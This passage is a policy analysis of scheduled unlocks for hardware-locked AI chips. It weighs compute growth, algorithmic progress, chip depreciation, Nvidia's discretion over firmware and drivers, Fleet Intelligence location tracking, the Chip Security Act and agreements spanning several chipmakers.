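Growth in computing capacity may slow. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading cluster of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions to the world's computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But the holder would keep losing ground unless the leading clusters' growth slowed to 1.6-fold a year.

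The later steps lose the most value. Each step releases the equivalent of 2,500 chips, but at 2.5-fold annual growth, the month-12 step adds as much to the holder's relative share as 1,000 chips would have on delivery day. The month-24 step adds as much as 400 chips and the month-36 step as much as 160. Together, the three steps add less than the quarter that was open from the start.

### What better algorithms change

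A fixed number of chips also does more each year, because developers find better training methods and data. Researchers usually measure this as the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the cost of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

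Higher estimates rest on thin data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for individual models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The results range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of around tenfold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a similar approach. Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found a range of 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, though he admitted that his answer might change from day to day.

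If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the holder's 10,000 chips at month 36 could train what would have taken 270,000 chips on delivery day, more than Colossus had. In absolute terms, the holder has 108 times the effective compute it started with, because the unlock's fourfold gain multiplies the 27-fold gain from algorithms.

The leading clusters get the same 27-fold improvement if they use the same algorithms. Writing *a* for the improvement,

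holder's gain / leaders' gain = 4*a* / 15.6*a* ≈ 0.26,

so *a* cancels out and the relative share is the same as before. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the two sides of this the access effect and the performance effect. More developers can reach a given level of performance over time, but the largest investors can also reach higher ones and so tend to discover new capabilities first.

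How much this matters depends on what the holder wants the compute for. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Once the leaders can recognize handwritten digits almost perfectly, for example, everyone else can catch up. A holder that wants AI for translation or running hospitals might be content with compute that unlocks in month 36. In direct competition, which could include military uses, a small lead can bring outsized rewards.

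Better algorithms are also a problem for the issuer if it set the cap to keep the holder's models below some level of capability. A holder kept at 25% for three years would still gain 27-fold in effective compute.

The assumption that everyone gains equally may overstate what the holder gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods to find the sources of past gains. Most individual improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by far more, and the reduction grew with scale. Compared with the older LSTM design, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, on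 a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose savings grow with scale.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a rival whose clusters grow 15.6-fold gets more out of the same methods than a holder whose compute grows fourfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the progress that did not depend on scale was only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. If only that progress continued, the holder would be about five times better off at month 36 instead of 108 times. This is probably too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments below 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³, which Ho calls "heroic". Even 10²³ is far below the roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations that 10,000 H100s would do in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. Ho also thinks that better data explains much of the recent progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026)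 adds that a lasting limit on compute might push researchers toward methods that suit small training runs.

The holder's engineers could also be better than their rivals'. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Even that advantage would not make up for having 312 times fewer chips. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to the amount of training compute, and they expect developers without better access to compute to fall behind.

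The holder might not need to train its own models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the best openly published models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. The holder could download one and run it on its chips, as long as somebody kept publishing such models.

### Who pays for the locked chips

Epoch's sales data list an H100 at $25,000, so the 10,000 chips in the running example would cost $250 million. (The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, presumably because that includes servers and networking.) Half of the chip-years in the first three years are locked. What that costs depends on how long a chip stays worth running:

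| Useful life | Value lost on locked capacity by month 36 | Value left at month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $63 million | $125 million |
| 5 years | $75 million | $100 million |
| 3 years | $125 million | None |
| 2 years | $156 million | None since month 24 |

The table assumes that chips lose value evenly over their lives. With a two-year life, the last two steps would release chips whose book value had already fallen to zero.

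Investors and chip companies disagree about which row is right. The large cloud companies write off their chips over five or six years, but Fortune (2026) reports an argument that the chips' real useful life is much shorter. The investor Michael Burry puts it at two to three years, while Nvidia defends four to six based on how customers use its chips, according to the National Law Review. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) estimated one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips every year. The Dig reports that in 2025 Amazon cut the write-off period for some of its servers to five years, citing the pace of AI, while Meta extended the period for most of its own to five and a half.

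theCUBE Research expects older chips to move to less demanding work, which would shorten their lives only from six years to about five. This seems the better guide for a holder with few alternatives, since it would go on using old chips that a cloud company had replaced. It also means that the unlocked chips would probably be useful for running models long after they had stopped being competitive for training large ones.

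A more direct way to measure the cost is to compare buying everything at once with buying in stages. Pilz, Heim and Brown report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a holder that bought the equivalent of 2,500 H100s on delivery day and again at each step would pay about $62 million, $44 million, $31 million and $22 million. The total is about $160 million, which is $90 million less than buying everything on the first day. Prices might not fall that fast, though. In May 2026, Epoch found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of chips. A shortage makes it more valuable to already have the chips, but it also raises the value of the work they can't do while locked.

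Some of the chips will also fail before they are fully unlocked. If 5% failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 8,600 would remain at month 36, and the holder would lose 9% of the compute scheduled for the three years. A three-year warranty would expire on the day of the last step. The holder should therefore ask for a warranty that starts, or at least restarts, when a chip reaches full capacity.

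Power costs much less than the chips. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 10,000 chips would need a 15-megawatt supply. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, running them at full power would cost about $10.5 million a year. A chip held to a quarter of its speed would still use more than a quarter of its full power, because its memory and cooling keep drawing electricity. If it used half, the holder would pay about $2.6 million more for electricity in the first year than it would for the same work on 2,500 unlocked chips. The locked capacity would lose $37.5 million in value over the same year, assuming a five-year life. However, Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, so by month 36 a new cluster could do the same work on about 40% of the electricity.

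In a simple sale, the holder bears all of these costs. If the holder instead paid in instalments, each at that day's price for the same capacity, the seller would bear the $90 million and the cost of financing the chips. The seller would presumably charge for that or prefer a customer who wanted unlocked chips. There is a good case for the issuer's government paying the difference, because the lock exists for its benefit.

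### Three ways to word the promise

In the running example, the holder is promised a fraction of the delivered chips. Each chip can enforce this on its own, but the holder bears the full risk that the chips age, break or fall behind newer ones.

The agreement could instead guarantee an absolute amount of compute, such as 158 million TPP at month 36, which is what 10,000 H100s supply when new. The supplier would then have to replace failed chips, but could use newer, faster ones. If leading chips were 4.1 times as fast by then, about 2,400 of them would supply the whole amount. The AI Diffusion rule's ceilings for companies were also absolute amounts. They were due to rise eightfold in two years, while leading clusters, growing 2.5-fold a year, would have grown about sixfold. A fixed timetable can therefore keep up with the frontier if its increases are steep enough.

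A promise of an absolute amount of compute needs a unit that will still be meaningful three years later. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips improved faster than raw speed. A supplier could therefore meet a promise made in TPP, which measures raw speed, with chips that are poor at the work the holder most wants to do.

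The last option is to promise a share of the frontier, for example that the holder's usable capacity will always be at least one-eightieth of the largest cluster. This comes closest to what a state worried about falling behind would want. But if the largest cluster grows 2.5-fold a year, the holder would need about 39,000 H100s by month 36, and it has only 10,000. Even if chips were unlocked as soon as they were needed, none would be left to unlock after about month 18, when the largest cluster would be four times its original size. After that, the supplier would have to ship more chips, and anyone able to block a shipment could block the increase. Delivering all 39,000 at the start would avoid this, but it would cost nearly $1 billion and leave 94% of the capacity locked on the first day.

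Somebody would also have to measure the frontier, which nobody outside the leading companies can do precisely. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch announced in September 2026 that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch estimates OpenAI's fleet by starting from the megawatts OpenAI has disclosed, assuming that its new chips match Nvidia's sales mix, and adjusting for an uncertain overhead. An earlier Epoch AI analysis says its author had no "great estimate" for each of the five leading developers. The number of chips required also depends on the measure chosen. Over three years, a promise tied to the largest single site would require about 88,000 chips at the recent rate of growth, more than twice as many as one tied to the 2019–2025 trend.

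An offline chip can't observe any of this. It can check the signature on a message saying that the leading cluster has reached 3.1 million H100s, but it can't check whether the number is true. The chip can track a date with a cycle counter or a public beacon, but for a share of the frontier it depends on whoever signs the figure. A signer who wanted to stall could understate the figure or wait for better data, and rivals would have a reason to hide their newest clusters.

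A workable compromise might keep the fixed dates as the latest each step could open and let a signed estimate of the frontier bring steps forward. If the estimate were missing or dishonestly low, the holder would lose only the earlier opening. The issuer would need to trust the signers not to exaggerate, so it would probably want several of them to agree, and a limit on how early any step could open.

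### Compute from outside the scheme

So far the holder has had no other compute. In practice it may own older, unlocked chips, make its own or rent them abroad, and the lock affects none of these. The table assumes that this other supply stays constant:

| Other compute, in H100s | Total on delivery day | Total at month 36 | Increase from the unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 10,000 | 300% |
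| 10,000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 60% |
| 50,000 | 52,500 | 60,000 | 14% |
| 300,000 | 302,500 | 310,000 | 2.5% |

The last row is roughly China's position. According to Epoch's sales data, Nvidia sold A800, H800 and H20 chips with a combined capacity of nearly 300,000 H100s between late 2022 and the end of 2024. Nvidia made these models for the Chinese market to fit within US export limits, and they have no scheduled lock. Epoch estimates that Huawei also produced Ascend chips equivalent to about 45,000 H100s in each of the first three quarters of 2024, more than four times the whole running example each time, though it warns against taking the ranges around those figures too literally.

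Smuggling adds some more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with over $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia. At the prices above, that could be 85,000 to 120,000 H100s.

For a holder in that position, a deal on 10,000 chips would hardly be worth negotiating, though a much larger one might be. Epoch estimates that only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. It also estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. A scheduled unlock of a million chips would therefore still matter a great deal to China, and an unlock of 10,000 might matter as much to a small country with no chip industry.

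Chips from outside the agreement make both the cap and the unlock less valuable. A holder with 50,000 other chips loses less if a scheduled unlock stalls, so it needs less protection against that. But the issuer also gets less from the cap and will offer less in return for it. If the issuer wants to limit the holder's total compute, the agreement would have to count the other chips too, which would require inspections because the locked chips can't detect them.

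Rented compute is the hardest to count. Pilz and colleagues note that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can reach many clusters through cloud services. A holder could rent 7,500 chips abroad on delivery day and have its full 10,000 from the start, so the cap would have almost no effect while the rental lasted. But the cloud company or its government could end the rental at any time, which is the kind of withdrawal the fixed dates are meant to prevent. The November 2026 rule already restricts large rentals to companies based in China.

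## Whether chipmakers end up deciding

Under most of the designs so far, the chipmaker could still interfere on each date of the schedule. How much it could interfere depends on its discretion, which here means the power to act alone to advance, delay or cancel an unlock, or to make it useless. An unlock is useless if the cap rises on time but the holder gains little from it, for example because other firmware slows the chip.

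Each party's discretion in the table is inferred from the published designs, assuming that the holder installs updates, that the chipmaker alone signs any firmware the approvers don't cover, and that any chip needing the date has only one source for it.

| Party | New license signed at each date | All licenses signed at the start | Dates in firmware that five approvers must all sign | Dates in fixed hardware |
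|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | All four powers | All four powers | Make useless | Make useless |
| Issuer | Advance, delay, cancel | Advance | No role | No role |
| One approver | No role | No role | Delay or cancel, if the firmware expires | No role |
| Time source | No role | Advance, delay, cancel | Advance, delay, cancel | Advance, delay, cancel |
| Foundry | All four, but only before delivery | Same | Same | Same |

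Some of these powers are weaker than they look. If the chip also has a cycle counter, shutting down the beacon can delay the steps but not cancel them. A foundry would have to alter a large share of the chips, and the holder would probably discover this by taking a few dozen apart. A holder that refuses updates also escapes most of the chipmaker's power to delay or cancel the steps. Even so, the chipmaker is the only party with some discretion after delivery under all four designs.

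### Why the chipmaker might decide

The chipmaker has the most power through firmware, but it can also interfere in less visible ways, such as through drivers. A GPU can't do any work without a driver, the software through which a server's programs send it jobs. Nvidia writes the drivers for its chips and chooses which models each release supports. The release notes for version 580 of its data center driver list boards from the H100's generation back to Maxwell, a design from the mid-2010s.

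Despite that long record of support, Nvidia could still drop a locked model from the list. If it did so in month 20, the cap would still rise to 75% and then 100% on schedule, and the old driver would keep working. But the holder would get no more fixes and might eventually be unable to run new AI software that needed a newer driver. The agreement could prevent this by requiring driver support for, say, two years after the last step.

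The chipmaker may also decide which chips count as genuine. Nvidia runs a remote attestation service that checks its GPUs against reference files describing their expected firmware. If an issuer relied on this service before signing more licenses, Nvidia could delay those licenses by leaving a firmware version out of the reference files. The two sides could avoid that by keeping their own copies of the files.

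A chipmaker might also prefer selling new chips to releasing capacity in old ones. Each step in the running example gives the holder the equivalent of 2,500 H100s, which it might otherwise have bought. If prices fell at their long-run rate, three purchases of that size would bring the chipmaker about $97 million. That is a small sum for Nvidia. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the company had made $2.4 billion in three months just from selling less advanced chips to China.

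With a million locked chips, the steps would compete with about $9.7 billion of new sales, a much stronger temptation. The temptation would be weaker during a shortage, because Nvidia could sell the same new chips to someone else. Payment in instalments would weaken it further.

The chipmaker could also want a step to come early to please a customer, as Petrie worried. Nvidia has fought limits on its sales. According to Eastland, it led a lobbying effort in 2025 against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before they went to China. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Nvidia's chief executive that the company had spent $5 million opposing it. The issuer therefore has as much reason to worry about an early release as the holder has to worry about a late one.

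Whatever the chipmaker prefers, its home government may be able to compel it to use any of these powers.

### What would hold the chipmaker back

A chipmaker that openly broke a schedule would alarm its other customers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia sees talk of tracking and backdoors (hidden ways into a chip) as a threat to its share of foreign markets. If buyers come to doubt American chips, Chinese competitors such as Huawei could gain.

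Reputation deters a chipmaker most when everyone can see the breach. If the chipmaker released firmware without the month-36 step, the holder could publish both versions. A late driver or slow support would be much easier to excuse. Intel let its On Demand program lapse without an announcement. If the chipmaker acted on government orders, customers might blame the government instead.

Another reply is that chipmakers already have the equipment to deliver licenses. Petrie suggests that the regulator decide on licenses and chipmakers distribute them from their existing servers, which would spare the regulator most of the technical work. A distributor could still withhold a license, but the issuer could avoid relying on the chipmaker's servers by sending the license straight to the holder or posting it on several public websites.

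Petrie also wants independent auditors and researchers to test the design, because chipmakers will mainly want to keep costs low and avoid disrupting their customers. Chipmakers could pay rewards for finding flaws, which would give them a reason to make the design secure from the start. He had in mind flaws that let an owner escape the lock. In a scheduled unlock, testers should also look for flaws that could stop a step from opening, and the rewards for those should be just as large.

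All of these remedies give the chipmaker reasons not to use its power without removing that power. Only shared keys reduce it, and only for the firmware they cover, which may not include the power-management firmware.

### Nvidia and the argument over kill switches

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators cited unnamed American experts, who had supposedly said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulators also pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips.

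Nvidia replied that its chips contained nothing of the kind and never should. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, the company argued that a kill switch, a built-in means of disabling a chip remotely, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 and which encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that the existence of government access alone undermined users' confidence. The company also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

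Only some of these objections apply to a scheduled unlock. Nvidia complained about controls that operate without the user's knowledge and consent, but the holder of a chip with a scheduled unlock would have agreed to the lock and might have inspected it. The objection that a kill switch creates a single point of failure is harder to answer, because the chipmaker's root key is also a single point of failure.

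The comparison with the car fits some designs better than others. A chip holder that needs a new license every quarter is much like the driver whose dealer keeps the remote control. If the chip already contains all the dates on which its permitted compute expands, the chipmaker no longer has that control, unless it can still change the chip's software.

Later that year Nvidia went further, stating that no feature of its GPUs lets Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. That may well be true now, but Nvidia could add such a feature later by signing new firmware, at least to chips whose owners install updates. After all, in 2021 it sold graphics cards designed to slow down when they detected cryptocurrency mining.

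A government in China's position would therefore be unlikely to accept a schedule on Nvidia's word. Chinese regulators were already worried about a chip that had no declared lock. They might find a declared lock with published code easier to accept, because they would at least know what to examine.

### How Fleet Intelligence became compulsory

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool for data centers in December 2025 and later named it Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers, and the program sends information about their GPUs to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia described the tool as optional and read-only, with no ability to change how a GPU works.

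The tool can also estimate where a chip is. TRT World reports that it measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether this kind of feature could serve as a backdoor, and Nvidia denied it.

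At the launch, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought that the tool would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. But within a year, in November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips.

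On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, ten times as many as in the running example. Nvidia gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and has not announced any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

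The tool can't slow or stop a chip, so it gives Nvidia no direct power over a scheduled unlock. But the episode shows that a chipmaker can make a voluntary program compulsory without changing the hardware, because its customers want the next generation of chips. The same pressure could work on a commercial holder. In month 20, the chipmaker could offer the holder early access to new chips if it installed firmware without the month-24 step, and the holder might well agree.

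A state that had an isolated data center and already held all its licenses would be harder to pressure, unless it wanted to buy more chips. The agreement could forbid the chipmaker from attaching such conditions to later sales, though it would be hard to prove that a refusal to sell was a punishment.

Nvidia also influences what customers do with chips they already have. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the company has warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business. It is unclear to what extent Nvidia chose that figure itself or was following legal advice about the new US rules.

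Nvidia has also stopped some sales. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule still allows licensed sales, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia responded by halting shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries.

Something similar happened with the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that the US government allowed into China. The government approved sales case by case, but Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed version. Chinese authorities may be the reason, since analysts had doubted from the start that they would let companies buy it. Official permission for a sale didn't guarantee that any chips would arrive. Locked chips that are already in the holder's data center avoid this problem,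 at least until the holder needs replacements.

In the same announcement, Nvidia said it was confident that Congress and the administration could decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. A Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls. Nvidia's position fits Petrie's advice that regulators should decide and chipmakers should carry out the decision. But Nvidia also wants the government to adapt the limits as technology advances, and a government that remains free to change the limits can't easily promise fixed dates.

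### The Chip Security Act and operating licenses

Congress may soon require location checks. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By November the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final package, Eastland reports. As of 4 December, Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

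The act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking or checking on advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae, an Argentine news site drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, sworn statements from companies and chips that transmit their location as acceptable methods. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The act would not let anyone switch off a chip, even one found in the wrong country.

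Under a scheduled unlock, the act would therefore have the chipmaker report on chip holders rather than decide whether they get more compute. A holder that kept its chips where it had promised would lose nothing directly. But according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the act would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft. That study could recommend locks.

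The argument over whether tracking is feasible shows another advantage chipmakers have. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsored the act and has designed chips himself, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. He said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

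Outside estimates suggest that tracking would be cheap. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million, according to research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cited in Transformer. The system would also need 100 to 500 servers around the world at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

The chipmaker in a scheduled unlock knows far more than the issuer or the holder about what its chips can do and how long a change would take. If it said in month 11 that a technical problem would delay the next step, the other two could not easily check. They would be better off agreeing before delivery on outside engineers who could examine the problem.

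Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper license. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. According to Infobae, Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor and make each chip verify its own license.

That would put the basic mechanism of a scheduled unlock into American law, though a lack of response would probably still count as a refusal. The same law could be useful for scheduled releases if it also allowed the issuer to sign licenses years ahead, each with its own starting date, and barred the chipmaker from replacing the license key in its firmware without the consent of everyone who signed the agreement. Foster's plan, as reported, includes neither provision.

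Another bill in the same defense package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. It sets an earliest date for sales to resume but not the latest date that a scheduled unlock needs, so a later government could extend the ban indefinitely.

### Binding several chipmakers at once

A lock on one company's chips gives customers a reason to buy from another. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), citing a law he voted for in 1998 that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. He opposes the new chip bills, and satellites are only one case, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

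He also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Even if each did only a tenth of an H100's work, together they would equal about 57,000 H100s, nearly six times the running example. An agreement with China that covered only American chips would exclude all of them.

Suppose the holder has the 10,000 locked H100s and 40,000 chips from its own industry, each a quarter as fast. If only the H100s are locked, its total capacity rises from 12,500 H100-equivalents on delivery day to 20,000 at month 36. If both kinds follow the same schedule, it rises from 5,000 to 20,000. The second arrangement gives the issuer a meaningful cap and the holder more to gain from each date.

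But the holder's own chipmaker would have the opposite bias from Nvidia. If China were the holder, it would have little to fear from a delay by Huawei, while the other side would fear that Huawei might quietly sign firmware that released everything at once. The lock on Huawei's chips would therefore need foreign approvers far more than the lock on Nvidia's would. China, in turn, would want its own signature to be required for any change to Nvidia's firmware. Each government would have to let the other hold a key to its leading chipmaker's products, which would be a large concession for either.

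Different companies' chips also need to follow the same rules. The simplest approach would be for the companies to share a license format, dates and beacon but keep their own locks. A common lock would be easier to inspect but harder to introduce. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (also known as *International Security Applications*), warn that companies often build security features deep into their own processors, so governments could struggle to make other manufacturers copy those features alone. They expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology and later replace it with one that every side trusts.

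Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc make the tamper-resistant enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then have a strong incentive to build something the other couldn't break into. They don't think this would work for the processor that checks licenses, because the bloc that made it could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. In a scheduled unlock, such a flaw could keep a step from opening. The other bloc could therefore make the enclosure, but the license check would have to use a shared design or one that both blocs had examined.

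A foundry could enforce a common rule on several chipmakers at once. TSMC in Taiwan makes advanced chips for many companies, so requiring it to make only designs with an approved lock would cover most of the American supply. The requirement would once have covered some Chinese designs too. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* explains that the November 2026 rule closes loopholes that let Chinese companies have AI chips made at TSMC, Samsung and elsewhere. As those companies move production to China, foreign foundries lose the ability to enforce the rule on them. An agreement would then need inspectors in Chinese fabrication plants, or at least an international register of plants and chips like the one Aarne and Petrie propose.

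Buying from several chipmakers would give some protection to a country with no chip industry of its own. If the holder in the running example bought 5,000 locked chips from each of two chipmakers in different countries, and one of them blocked the month-12 step, the holder would have the use of 3,750 full chips instead of 5,000. If a single chipmaker had supplied all 10,000 and blocked the step, the holder would have had only 2,500. The issuer would get some protection too, because a chipmaker that released its chips early could release only half of the total. However, the holder would have to run two kinds of hardware with different drivers, and it would be harder to train one large model across all of its chips.
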